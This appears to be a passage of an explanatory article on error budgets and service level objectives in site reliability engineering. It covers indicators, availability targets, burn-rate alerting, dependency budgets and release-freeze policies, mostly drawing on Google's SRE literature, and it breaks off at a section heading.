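# Error budgets and service level objectives: setting and spending a tolerance for failure

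## Service reliability targets and why they stop short of 100%

An error budget is the amount of failure that the operators of a software service agree in advance to accept. They set a target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed over four weeks, and the other 0.1% is the budget. As long as some of the budget remains, developers may release new versions. When it runs out, releases slow or stop while engineers work on reliability. Google developed the method for its own services. It rests on the judgement that operators should not try to prevent every failure.

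### Developers, operators and the start of SRE

A live software service is a program that runs continuously on its owner's computers while people, or other programs, use it over a network. Examples include Gmail and the storage system from which a photo site fetches its pictures. Companies have traditionally split the work between developers, who write the software and add features, and operations staff, also called system administrators, who install it, monitor it and repair it whenever it breaks, day or night.

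Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's book on the subject, describes a conflict between developers and operators. Developers want to launch features and see people use them, while operators want nothing to break on their shift. Google estimates that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, so the safest choice for operators is to prevent change. They therefore put checks in front of every launch, sometimes one for each fault that ever caused an outage. Developers respond by having fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", which avoid the checks.

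The chapter's author, Ben Treynor Sloss, joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven engineers. He had only worked in software engineering, and he set up the team the way he would have wanted to work in it. He hired people who could program and had them write software to do what administrators did by hand. He called this site reliability engineering, or SRE. Google caps manual operations at 50% of its SRE teams' time so that the rest goes into engineering. Its engineers described the practice in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, and a companion workbook followed two years later. Most of the reasoning below comes from these books and from other Google staff, so it reflects the views of people who invented the method and like it.

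### Indicator, objective and agreement

Google trains its engineers on an imaginary website that finds where a phrase occurs in Shakespeare. The site is a good example for explaining three terms that people often confuse.

A service level indicator (SLI) measures how well a service works, usually as the number of good events divided by the number of valid events. Deciding what counts as a good event can be difficult. In a story from *Available . . . or not?* (Ross, Brown and colleagues, 2017), an engineer counts every request to which the web server returns the standard success code. One day the dashboard shows 99.7% while users complain that their searches return nothing. The server has answered 997 of the 1,000 requests it received in 24 hours, but at the usual rate of 100 a second it should have received more than eight million. A typing error in a configuration file had cut the front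 of the site off from the machines behind it. The engineers then choose a stricter definition, under which a user must be able to open the site, enter a query and get a result within five seconds. They write a program that imitates a user and tries to do this. On its worst day in a week of tests, the site passes 80% of the time.

A service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a stated period. For the Shakespeare site, the SLO might be that 99.5% of searches over any four weeks return a result within five seconds.

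A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with customers that sets penalties for missing a stated level of service. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, imagine a customer who pays $10,000 a month to send the site up to a million searches a day. If availability falls below 99% in a month, the company refunds $2,000, and below 80% it refunds $5,000. The SLA is normally looser than the internal objective (99.9% against 99.95%, for example), so engineers can notice a problem before it costs money. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends telling the two apart by what happens when the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is an objective. Google Search has no SLA with the public, though an outage still costs the company advertising revenue.

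Once money depends on the indicator, it also depends on the rules about which events are valid. Ross and Rensin give two cases. In one, a customer releases a faulty mobile app that sends twice its permitted number of queries for two days, and the site rejects the excess. If those rejections count as failures, the month's success rate drops to 97.8%, although the service did nothing wrong. In the other, an operator accidentally installs an empty file of customer quotas before going home, and the site turns away its three largest customers for 12 hours. That month's success rate is 98.3%. Both cases produce the same error message, but excluding those errors would be fair in the first case and dishonest in the second, so a person has to decide which errors to count.

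### What the nines mean

Engineers describe high availability by its number of nines: 99.9% is "three nines" and 99.999% is "five nines". Each additional nine cuts the permitted failure to a tenth. Google's *Availability Table* converts the percentages into time:

| Target | Downtime allowed per 30 days | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
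| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 25.9 seconds | 5.26 minutes |

An availability target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, which is enough time for an on-call engineer to wake up, find a fault and undo it. A target of 99.99% allows about four minutes, which leaves the engineer little time to do more than start responding, so software has to do most of the recovery.

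Measuring availability in minutes of uptime works for a system that is either up or down, but large services are rarely completely one or the other. Google spreads its services around the world, so some part of each is nearly always working. Google's *Embracing Risk* therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A service with a daily target of 99.99% that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet the target.

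*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Google's office applications, then called G Suite, shows that both methods distort. Anyone who counts minutes must first decide when a partly broken service is "down". The G Suite contract counted a minute as down if more than 5% of requests failed, so a minute with 5.1% failures counted the same as one with 99%. Counting requests removes the threshold but gives more weight to busy users, and the most active G Suite users were 1,000 times as active as the least. People also stop trying when a service is down, which makes the outage look smaller than it was, while programs may retry so often that they inflate the failure count.

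A single percentage also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Ten seconds of failure every hour and one six-hour outage per quarter both give about 99.7% availability. Users can retry after a ten-second failure and carry on, but they lose most of a working day in a six-hour outage. Hauer and colleagues' measure uses each user's requests to work out when the service was up or down for that person, then adds up the minutes across users. It repeats the calculation over many lengths of time to distinguish long outages from short ones. Many services still report a plain success rate, which is easier to compute.

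### The case against 100%

Using a service also depends on a phone or laptop, a home network, an internet provider and a power grid, all of which sometimes fail. Google gives the example of a smartphone that works 99% of the time. If its owner makes 10,000 requests, and the phone and the service fail independently, about 101 requests fail with a 99.99% service and about 100 with a 99.999% service. No user could detect the difference. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. It suggests that where a service has no clear link to revenue, its operators might aim for an error rate below that of internet providers, so that users can't distinguish the service's errors from their provider's.

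This works best for failures that resemble a bad connection and go away on a second attempt, and less well for the deeper layers of a system. Google builds the machines that first receive users' connections to be extremely reliable, because a request lost there never reaches the application.

The cost of reliability rises steeply. Google says from experience that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it, but it publishes no data to support the figure. Part of the cost is spare machines that can take over when others fail. The rest is the opportunity cost of features that engineers would have built instead of working on reliability.

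*Embracing Risk* puts numbers on the other side of the ledger. Take a service with $1 million in revenue, in which every request is worth the same, and raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The gain is 0.09 percentage points:

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worthwhile if it costs less than $900. The next nine is worth $90. A service with $1 billion in revenue would gain $900,000 from the first step, so a large company can rationally buy reliability that a small one cannot. The example is best read as a way of asking the question, because it treats every failed request as a lost sale, which overstates the gain when users simply try again, and it ignores customers who get fed up and leave for good, which understates it.

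Ross and colleagues illustrate opportunity cost with the Shakespeare site, which earns one cent per successful query. At 100 queries a second and an 80% success rate, it makes $25.23 million a year, just above the owners' target of $25 million. An engineer could spend six months either reducing slow queries from 18% to 0.5% or working on a better search algorithm that might bring 20% more traffic. Ross and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could easily make up for the revenue lost to poor availability, but their figures put the two options close together. Fixing the slow queries would bring in about $5.5 million a year, and the algorithm about $5 million. If many users with a slow query wait or retry, the fix would bring in less than the algorithm. The owners cannot judge the reliability work without knowing what else the engineer would have done.

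Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the workbook, gives another argument against a 100% target. Change is the leading cause of outages, and it includes security patches and new hardware as well as new features. A team that reached 100% could stay there only by never changing the service again, and its users would eventually leave. A team with a 100% target would also spend all its time reacting, because components inevitably fail. This seems to be Google's most robust argument, because it would hold even if users had perfect connections and owners had unlimited money.

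### Different targets for different services

In the Google interview *In Conversation*, Treynor Sloss says that choosing the right target below 100% is a product question, not a technical one, and depends on what users will be happy with, given what they pay and what alternatives they have. The decision belongs to whoever has the authority to trade features against reliability, usually a product manager.

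Google sets different reliability targets for different services. Businesses pay for its office products and use them for daily work, so when Gmail stops, work at those companies stops too. For a typical office service, Google might set an external target of 99.9% per quarter, with a stricter internal target and a contract that includes penalties. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, the site served consumers and was changing and growing fast. Google gave it a lower target than the office products because new features mattered more at that stage.

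How customers use a service can matter as much as who they are. Advertisers mostly used Google's campaign management website during business hours, so for a time Google took it offline for scheduled maintenance and did not count this as unplanned downtime. Bigtable, one of Google's large storage systems, has some users who need immediate answers and others who run long analyses and care only about total throughput. Google can give each group its own clusters of machines to avoid paying for reliability that the second group doesn't need. The clusters for analysis may cost as little as 10–50% of what the fast ones cost.

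### The target as a maximum

Google also treats the target as a ceiling. A team with an objective of 99.99% should beat it, but only slightly. If it does much better, it has probably passed up chances to add features, clean up old code or cut running costs.

Exceeding a reliability target also causes problems, because users come to expect the higher level. Ross and Rensin describe a service with a target of 99%, which permits 1.68 hours of downtime a week. It runs at 99.99% for six months, then goes down for a few hours one night. The engineers on call have left their pagers on their desks, because the objective covers support only during office hours. Customers who have built the service into their own systems are frantic, because six months of almost unbroken service have led them to expect far more than the team promised.

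Chubby is a lock service at Google that programs on many machines use to settle which of them may act on a shared resource. According to Google, its global version failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that could not work without it. When it did go down, those services went down too, often in view of the public. In response, Google's engineers deliberately take Chubby down in any quarter when no real failure has pushed its availability below its target. Teams that depend on it too heavily then find out early, while there are still few such dependencies to remove.

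Google does something similar with a group of servers meant only for testing, which some experimental services had come to rely on. Once a quarter, the owners send out a warning and block nearly all traffic for several hours, or until something important breaks. They then help the affected teams move elsewhere. Hilton (2021) reports in *SRE fundamentals 2021* that Google Cloud was still using periodic downtime in some services. The tactic suits infrastructure, whose users are mostly engineers who can redesign their software in response, but it would be harder to defend for a consumer service such as email.

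In *Introduction*, Treynor Sloss writes that 100% is the wrong reliability target for "basically everything", and names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as notable exceptions. *Embracing Risk* observes that the tolerance for failure in safety-critical systems is typically part of the product's definition, whereas at Google, engineers and product owners have to work it out together.

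## How an error budget is calculated, divided and monitored

To turn an error budget from a percentage into a number of permitted failures, engineers multiply it by the number of valid events:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × valid events in the period

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses the example of an online game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. If the objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, up to 1,000 may fail in that period.

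A service with several objectives has several budgets. In Google's *Example SLO Document*, one objective covers successful responses and others cover speed, and the team has to act when any one of the budgets runs out. The objective for successful responses is 97%, which allows 30,000 failures in a million requests. This figure came from measuring the service for four weeks and rounding down, and the document says that nobody has checked whether the numbers match what users experience.

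An error budget lets engineers compare incidents by the share of the budget each one uses. Google gives the example of a mobile game with an objective of 97% and a four-week budget of 109,897 failed requests. A faulty release causes 14,066 errors before engineers undo it four hours later, which uses 13% of the budget. A broken database server takes 20 hours to restore and causes 72,000 errors, or 65%. The server failure happens once in five years, while the company has two or three bad releases a year. Over time, bad releases use two to three times as much of the budget, so the company gains more from safer releases than from a better server.

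### Calendar periods and rolling windows

A calendar budget resets on a fixed date. A team that spends its whole monthly budget on 31 March has a full one on 1 April, although its users still remember the outage. A rolling window always covers the most recent days, for example the last 28, and the team regains budget as old failures drop out. Suppose Thurgood's game loses 900 requests on 3 March and another 200 on 10 March, which puts it 100 over its budget. On 31 March the first 900 failures leave the window, and if traffic is steady and no other requests have failed, the team has 800 to spend.

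Google prefers rolling windows for day-to-day decisions because they are closer to what users experience. It recommends a whole number of weeks, usually four, because a 30-day window sometimes contains four weekends and sometimes five, and weekend traffic can be very different from weekday traffic. Calendar periods fit better with quarterly planning and customers' bills, but nobody knows in the middle of a quarter how many requests will arrive by the end. Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring* describes a monitoring product that extrapolates from the traffic so far. If a service gets busier, its expected total goes up, and the remaining budget can rise even though no failure has dropped out of the period.

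### A year at 99.99%

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) shows how little time a strict target leaves for repairs. Its example is a service that aims for 99.99% availability over a year. The service has five critical dependencies, which are other services whose failure brings it down too, and each is available 99.999% of the time. It is split into five parts, called shards, that each handle a fifth of the traffic and cannot take over from one another. Engineers install changes on one shard at a time, so a bad change should affect only a fifth of users. Each year, they expect one outage of the whole service and three that affect a single shard.

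| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the year | 0.01% of 525,600 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Outages of the five dependencies | 5 × 0.001% of 525,600 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Left for the service's own outages | 53 − 26 | 27 minutes |
| Expected outages, weighted by traffic affected | (1 × 100%) + (3 × 20%) | 1.6 |
| Time available for each outage | 27 ÷ 1.6 | 17 minutes |
| Left for repair | 17 − 2 − 5 | 10 minutes |

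In the last step, monitoring software takes two minutes to detect the outage and alert someone, and the engineer on call takes five minutes to start investigating. That leaves ten minutes to fix the problem, or at least stop it affecting users.

Treynor and colleagues identify three ways to improve the result: have fewer outages, make each one affect fewer users, or recover faster. Shards matter because if all four outages hit every user, each could last only 6.75 minutes, and the budget would run out before the engineer had started work. The calculation also relies on averages. A second full outage in the same year, with the same 17 minutes of downtime, would bring the total to 44 minutes against the 27 available. A team that plans for exactly 99.99% in a typical year should therefore expect to miss that target in a year with more downtime than usual.

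### The rule of the extra nine

Google's rule of thumb is that a critical dependency needs one more nine than the service that relies on it, because failures in different dependencies add up. A service at 99.99% therefore needs dependencies at 99.999%. Treynor and colleagues suppose that a service's owners reserve half of the error budget for their own mistakes and half for dependencies. A typical service has five to ten critical dependencies, so each may use only a tenth to a twentieth of the total budget.

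Requiring each dependency to have one more nine of availability than the service limits it to a tenth of the service's error budget. This works well for five dependencies, but ten could use up the whole budget and leave nothing for the service's own faults.

Treynor and colleagues argue that dependencies do not need another nine of availability for each layer of depth. Requiring two extra nines for dependencies of dependencies, three for the next layer, and so on assumes that every service relies on ten others, each of which relies on ten different ones, which makes 1,111 services after four layers. Real systems share many of their components. If a database sits underneath three of a service's dependencies, its failure still causes only one outage, so the owners should count it once, however deep it lies.

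When a dependency is not reliable enough, the team that relies on it can try to keep its service working through the dependency's failures, for instance by caching recent answers and serving those for a while. It can also redesign the service so that the dependency is no longer critical, or promise its own users lower availability.

### Why extra copies help less than the arithmetic suggests

Another remedy is to run several copies. If one copy of some data is available 99.9% of the time, three copies in different places should all be unavailable at once only 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 of the time:

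1 − 0.001³ = 0.999999999

Three redundant copies of a component with three nines of availability would together provide nine nines if they failed independently. Treynor and colleagues say that in practice copies never fail completely independently, so the result is much better than three nines but far short of nine. Google gives the same warning about running a service in two zones. The copies may share a network, a control system or a faulty configuration file, any of which can take both down.

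Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010), in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, measured how often failures coincide, using a year of data from tens of Google's storage clusters. Each cluster had 1,000 to 7,000 nodes (a node is a storage program running on one machine). They grouped failures that began within two minutes of each other and found that 37% of failures belonged to a group of at least two. They estimated that an unrelated failure had only an 8% chance of landing in such a group. Some groups followed a power cut, and others came from planned upgrades that restarted machines one after another.

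Whether failures are correlated has a large effect on what engineers should spend money on. According to the model in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, correlated failures shorten the average time to failure by a factor of at least 100. For data that the system splits into six blocks with three spares, recovering 10% faster would reduce unavailability by 19% if failures were independent, but with realistic correlations, recovering 90% faster reduces it by only 6%.

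Physical distance doesn't protect against failures in shared software or data. Google's report on its outage of 12 June 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a program that checks customers' quotas and had separate copies in each region. Google had installed a new version region by region without trouble, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When such a change arrived with some fields mistakenly left blank, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds and the program crashed everywhere.

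### Dividing the budget among teams

A company can also divide a budget among the teams that build different parts of a product. GitLab, which hosts software projects for other companies, has a target of 99.95% over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes of failure. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, a page in its staff handbook, gives every product team the same 20 minutes, however many features it owns.

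Each team's 20 minutes is a percentage expressed as time. GitLab multiplies the share of a team's operations that failed or were too slow by the number of minutes in 28 days. A team with 0.1% bad results has used 40 minutes, even if its features were never completely down. Every team can have the same 20 minutes because each handles a separate slice of the traffic, so if every slice meets 99.95%, the whole does too. Critical dependencies are different because every request needs all of them, so their failures add up.

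The method is less fair when a shared database fails and every team loses budget at once. GitLab does not automatically remove such incidents from a team's total. It expects short incidents to make little difference over 28 days and considers correcting the total manually for longer ones.

### Burn rate and when to alert someone

A team that checked its error budget only at the end of the month would find out too late that it was gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that alerting an engineer whenever the error rate goes above the permitted 0.1% produces too many unnecessary alerts. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of a 30-day budget, so an engineer could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the objective. Waiting until errors have continued for an hour is too slow, because a total outage would use 140% of the month's budget before anyone was alerted.

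Google's solution is to measure how fast the budget is going:

burn rate = current error rate ÷ (1 − SLO)

With an objective of 99.9%, an error rate of 0.1% gives a burn rate of 1, which uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period. An error rate of 1% gives a burn rate of 10 and uses up a 30-day budget in three days. In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the same budget lasts 43 minutes.

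To set an alert, a team decides what share of the budget it is willing to lose before someone responds, and over what length of time. *How to alert on SLOs*, a guide to doing this in Google's monitoring product, gives the formula:

burn rate = share of budget spent × period ÷ alert window

A 30-day period has 720 hours. Google recommends three alerts as a starting point:

| Budget spent | Alert window | Burn rate | Error rate at 99.9% | Response |
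|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4 | 1.44% | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6 | 0.6% | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1 | 0.1% | Ticket for a working day |

The thresholds depend on the percentages in the first column, which are a judgement about how much loss justifies waking someone up. They also depend on the length of the period, so the first threshold would be 13.44 with a 28-day period.

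One alert isn't enough, because it misses any problem below its threshold. In Google's example, a single alert set at a burn rate of 36 would never fire for a problem with a burn rate of 35, which would still exhaust the budget in 20.5 hours. The slower alerts catch such problems. In a total outage, the average error rate over the past hour passes the fast alert's 1.44% threshold after about 52 seconds.

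With a long window, an alert can continue after engineers fix a serious outage, because the average over the past hour can stay above the threshold for most of another hour. Google therefore adds a second window, a twelfth as long, and sounds the alert only if the burn rate is too high in both. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses the threshold at once, and the one-hour average crosses it about five minutes later, which starts the alert. The alert stops five minutes after the errors do. The short window alone would sound the alert when little of the budget had been spent, since five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 uses less than 0.2% of it.

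Teams may have to adapt the scheme to their tools. Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* says that the company's burn-rate alerts can look back at most 24 hours, which rules out the three-day window.

### Few requests and extreme targets

Burn rates are only meaningful when a service receives enough requests. Google describes a service that gets ten requests an hour and has an objective of 99.9%. It receives 7,200 requests in 30 days, so its error budget allows seven failures. A single failure makes the error rate for that hour 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 (Google mistakenly gives 1,000), and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. The system pages an engineer immediately, though the cause may have been one user's bad connection.

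Google suggests several remedies, all of which have drawbacks. A team can generate artificial requests to get more data, but these cover only some of what users do, and if they succeed while real requests fail, they hide the problem. It can monitor several small services together, but one of them might then fail completely without triggering an alert. It can have the user's software retry automatically, so a single failure does less harm. It can also lower the objective, if users would be just as happy.

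Google says that when each request is valuable and can't be repeated, an alert based on the error budget comes too late, and investigating every failure may make sense.

Burn-rate alerts also work poorly for very low and very high targets. With a target of 90%, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the alert at 14.4 can never go off. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data. Treynor and colleagues recommend quarterly budgets for targets above 99.99%, but a quarterly budget at 99.999% still allows less than a minute and a half of total outage. Engineers can only meet such a target by making total outages very unlikely. If they first release a change to 1% of users and it fails for all of them, the month's budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

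### How the indicator changes the answer

The choice of indicator determines how failures are counted in these calculations, and it can change whether a service has met its objective. Suppose a service has steady traffic and a target of 99.9% over 30 days, and 6% of its requests fail for one hour. If failed requests are counted, it has lost the equivalent of 3.6 minutes, about 8% of its budget. Under a rule like the one in the G Suite contract, where a minute counts as down if more than 5% of requests fail, it has lost 60 minutes and missed its objective. If instead 4% of requests fail in every minute of the month, the service has no downtime under that rule, but it has used 40 times its budget as measured by failed requests.

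Where a service is measured also matters. The Shakespeare site's dashboard missed an outage because it counted only the requests that reached the server. Measurements from code in the user's browser come closer to what people experience, but someone has to build and run a system to collect them.

Google recommends checking an indicator against complaints. In its example, budget losses and support tickets mostly rise and fall together, but one day has 40 tickets and no budget loss. Either the tickets were about something other than reliability, or the indicator missed an outage that users noticed.

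### Windowed user-uptime

Hauer and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at a better indicator. They had found that the usual measures depended on arbitrary thresholds or gave too much weight to busy users. They had also tried sending artificial requests at regular intervals. This works for a simple network, but an office application has hundreds of operations, and searching a mailbox with a few messages is a different task from searching one with millions. After years of work they still could not imitate real use, so they used each user's own requests as the test.

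If a request succeeds, they count the service as up for that user until the next request, and if it fails, they count it as down. Suppose someone opens a message at 9:00, fails to open another at 9:10, succeeds at 9:14 and then does nothing until 11:00. The service was up for ten minutes and down for four. The long gap doesn't count, because for Gmail they ignore any gap of more than 30 minutes. Adding up all users gives:

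user-uptime = total minutes up ÷ (total minutes up + total minutes down)

In a simulation with 10,000 users and a 15-minute outage in one hour, this measure was close to the true availability of 75%. The plain success rate was also close but varied more, and it fell too low once the simulated users started retrying.

The second part of the method is to find the worst minute, the worst hour, the worst day and so on in a quarter, and plot the availability of each. A sharp bend in the curve shows roughly how long the most damaging incident lasted. In one example, availability was 99.991% for the whole quarter and 92% for the worst minute, and a bend at two hours pointed to a single incident of that length.

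In Google's data, 1% of the users in one large group produced 62% of all events, so the success rate mostly reflected their experience. In another case, Gmail's success rate for a customer with more than 100,000 users fell sharply, but user-uptime barely changed. An outside program could not copy large mailboxes and kept retrying for a handful of people.

The windows also showed a difference between two products with the same monthly availability, 99.972%. Most of the downtime for Hangouts, a chat service, came from one four-hour episode, while Drive, a file service, had many short failures that would recur every month until someone fixed the cause.

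Hauer and colleagues, who invented the measure, chose these cases themselves. They rescaled the published curves because Google keeps its true availability secret, so readers can compare the curves' shapes but can't tell how reliable the products were. The measure also requires a record of every user's operations. Introducing it across G Suite took about a year, mostly spent deciding which operations should count.

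### Why objectives are hard to define

Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, think the difficulty is more fundamental than the choice of formula. Both worked at Google on cloud computing, where customers rent machines, storage and networks. They call objectives "insanely hard to specify". Customers want different things and often cannot say what they want in measurable terms. Even the "uptime" of a rented machine could mean that the provider has allocated the machine, that its operating system is running, or that other computers can reach it over the internet.

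Mogul and Wilkes also see companies using one objective for several purposes. A contract needs a loose target that the provider will rarely miss, but few customers would be happy with a service that only just met it. Engineers who build on the service need different information, such as whether two zones are likely to fail together. Operators need a warning before customers notice a problem. A single objective used for all these purposes serves none of them well, but each additional objective costs money to measure, and customers don't want to read a long list.

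Some results depend on how customers behave. A provider can't guarantee network speed to a customer whose software is too slow to use it, and because customers share machines, a burst of activity from one customer can slow down others. Mogul and Wilkes propose setting expectations for both sides, so that the provider's commitment applies only while the customer behaves as agreed. They offer this for discussion and report no trial of it.

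They also object that nines treat all outages of the same length as equal. For a shop, an hour offline on Black Friday is much worse than an hour on a quiet day in March. One long outage also uses the same amount of error budget as several short ones with the same total length, but there is no general answer to which is worse. Hauer and colleagues regard short failures as a nuisance and long ones as serious. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, however, says in a footnote that one four-hour outage a month would probably upset fewer users than four one-hour outages. Mogul and Wilkes think it depends on the use. People at a cash machine would rather wait an extra 15 seconds now and then than have to come back another day, whereas some software takes so long to restart that even a short interruption does a lot of damage.

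Mogul and Wilkes point out that customers may discover that stored data has been lost only years or decades later, when they try to read it. Until then, a four-week budget would show no failure.

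## How the budget decides between new releases and reliability work

A team can use its remaining error budget to settle the conflict between developers and operators. Companies reinforce this conflict by judging developers on speed and operators on stability. Google adds that developers know how much work goes into writing and releasing the code, while operators know how the live service is doing, so neither group can easily check the other's claims.

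Most teams reach an informal compromise between new releases and reliability work, but it may only reflect who negotiates better. With an error budget, whether releases go ahead depends on how much of the budget is left, so operators don't have to prove that a particular release is dangerous, nor developers that it is safe.

### Four disputed choices

Google's developers and operators typically disagree about how well software should handle unexpected events, how much to test it, how often to release it, and how cautiously to roll out each release.

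Software breaks too often if it handles unexpected conditions badly, but a team that puts all its effort into hardening may end up with a very stable product that nobody wants. The error budget helps the team decide how much hardening is enough. If a slow database uses 30% of the budget every month, making the service cope with it is probably worth delaying new features, but if it uses 1%, the features can come first.

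Too little testing leads to embarrassing outages and leaks of private data, while too much can make a company lose its market. With plenty of budget left, developers can test less and release sooner. When the budget is nearly gone, they have a reason to ask for more tests themselves, because another bad release would block their next launch. Google calls such a team "self-policing". The weakness is that the budget only reflects failures that have already happened, so a team that stopped testing yesterday has as much budget today as if it had kept testing.

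Every release carries some risk, but releasing less often to protect a short budget can backfire. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that frequent releases contain fewer changes, which makes each one easier to undo. A team that saves up a month of changes for one big release may be taking a larger risk than before.

The last dispute is about staged rollouts, in which a team first gives a new version to a small share of users. In Google's example, a new release fails 20% of requests. If everyone gets it at once, a service with a 99.9% objective loses about 30% of its four-week budget in an hour. If only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, the overall error rate is 1%, and the same hour uses 1.5% of the budget. Small, short trials can miss faults, since some problems appear only under heavy load and won't show up at a quiet time of day. Longer trials mean fewer releases, because Google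 advises running only one at a time, and a team that releases daily can't spend a week on each. A team can move through the stages quickly when it has plenty of budget left, but should slow down when the budget is running low.

### An example policy, clause by clause

Teams write down in advance what they will do when the budget runs out. Thurgood's example policy is for the online game from the previous section and covers both its daily server updates and its weekly phone app updates.

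As long as the game meets its objective, releases go ahead as usual. If it has overspent its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes, including changes to data, until the game meets its objective again. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for what Google calls P0 problems, the highest-priority ones, for which engineers drop everything else.

The policy then separates the freeze from the question of what the developers should work on, which depends on the cause:

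| Cause or finding | Must the team work on reliability? |
|---|---|
| The team's own bug or procedural error used up the budget | Yes |
| A review found a way to make the service less dependent on another system | Yes |
| The monitoring missed failures that would have put the service over its budget | Yes |
| The whole company had a network problem | No |
| Another team's service failed, and that team has frozen its own releases | No |
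| Load tests or security testers used up the budget | No |
| The monitoring counted errors that affected no users | No |

When another team caused the failure, the exemption applies only if that team has stopped its own releases to fix the problem. Otherwise each team could blame the other and keep releasing.

The freeze applies even when the developers didn't cause the failure. After a company-wide network failure, for example, the game's developers may keep writing features, but they can't release them. Google defends this on the grounds that everyone shares responsibility for uptime. The freeze also protects users who have just had a month of poor service, whoever was at fault. The drawback is that finished changes accumulate unreleased.

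Under the policy, even a fix for the cause of the overspend can go out during a freeze only if it has the highest priority or concerns security. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* is more practical and exempts urgent fixes for any cause of the increased errors.

Two further clauses apply even when the budget has not run out. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a review, known as a postmortem, and create at least one P0 task to address the root cause. With a budget of 1,000 failed requests, this applies to any incident that causes more than 200. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must make it a P0 item in the next quarter's plan. This second clause covers recurring failures that are each too small to require a review.

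Finally, if people disagree about the calculation or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

Thurgood writes that the policy is not a punishment for missing the objective and that halting change is undesirable. But *Issue #107* of SRE Weekly, a newsletter for reliability engineers, described the measures in another Google escalation policy as "almost punitive in nature".

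### The budget as a feedback controller

One rule is to halt releases when the error budget runs out. Google calls this "bang-bang" control, an engineering term for on/off feedback control. A feedback controller measures a result, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. A simple thermostat, for example, turns the heating fully on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The release rule is easy to understand, but it changes nothing until the budget is gone, so a team with 1% of its budget left may release as freely as a team with 99%.

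On/off control works badly when there is a delay. Radiators stay hot after the thermostat switches them off, so the room swings between too warm and too cold. An error budget has similar delays. A four-week total of errors rises slowly when a small fault appears, and it stays high for weeks after engineers have fixed a large one.

A freeze can also cause failures after it ends. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) write in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* that when Google freezes a service over Black Friday or New Year's, it expects an unusually high number of failures the following week, as all the delayed changes reach users. A team that ends a freeze with a large backlog may therefore soon overspend its error budget again.

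Hilton and colleagues suggest that a team that freezes releases when its error budget runs out should wait until it has regained about 20% of the budget before resuming, so that a minor problem doesn't cause another freeze the next day. They regard a freeze as a last resort. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could first increase that to 50% until the service is back within its objective. It could also pay for spare capacity, if that would prevent the failures, or appoint someone to study the causes, with a promise from the business to act on the findings.

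Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, describe a graded response with four steps. Monitoring software first alerts the operators. If they can't solve the problem alone, they bring in the developers. If the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the operators block releases. If the 90-day budget also runs out, they ask the company's executives for more engineers.

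They test this policy on an imaginary service that has an objective of 99.9% and normally fails 0.05% of requests. One day a fault raises the error rate to 0.15%. The operators receive a ticket after about five days and call in the developers after seven. The developers' first repair reaches users on day 16 and doesn't help. By then the developers can't go back to the old version either, because two weeks of daily releases have been built on top of the fault. Releases stop on day 20, and the executives get involved on day 60. These dates assume that the budget was full when the fault began. In a true rolling window, ordinary errors would already have used half of it, and the 30-day budget would have run out on day 15.

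As the example shows, delay also weakens a graded response. The early steps help only if people act on them while they can still undo the release that caused the problem.

Tipton and Bramley disagree with Thurgood's policy on short, severe outages. In another of their examples, a faulty dependency causes half of a service's requests to fail for an hour. This uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and normal errors push the service over the limit. The team that runs the dependency quickly finds the cause and undoes its change. Thurgood's policy would stop releases until enough old failures had left the four-week window. Tipton and Bramley would let them continue because the problem is solved and unlikely to return. Their rule avoids a pointless freeze, but it relies on operators' judgement about whether a failure will recur, rather than on a number everyone can see.

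Alex Hidalgo, a former Google engineer, objects altogether to the rule that teams should ship features when they have budget and work on reliability when they don't. In the Google podcast episode *The One With SLOs*, he says that spending so much time on this idea was one of the biggest mistakes in the company's first two books. Some teams, for example, run software that others write and can't stop its releases. Hidalgo, who works for Nobl9, which sells software for managing objectives, would rather teams use the budget to inform better discussions. This makes sense for teams that can't control releases. For other teams, a discussion without agreed consequences could easily turn back into the negotiation that the budget was meant to replace.

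### One service over a quarter

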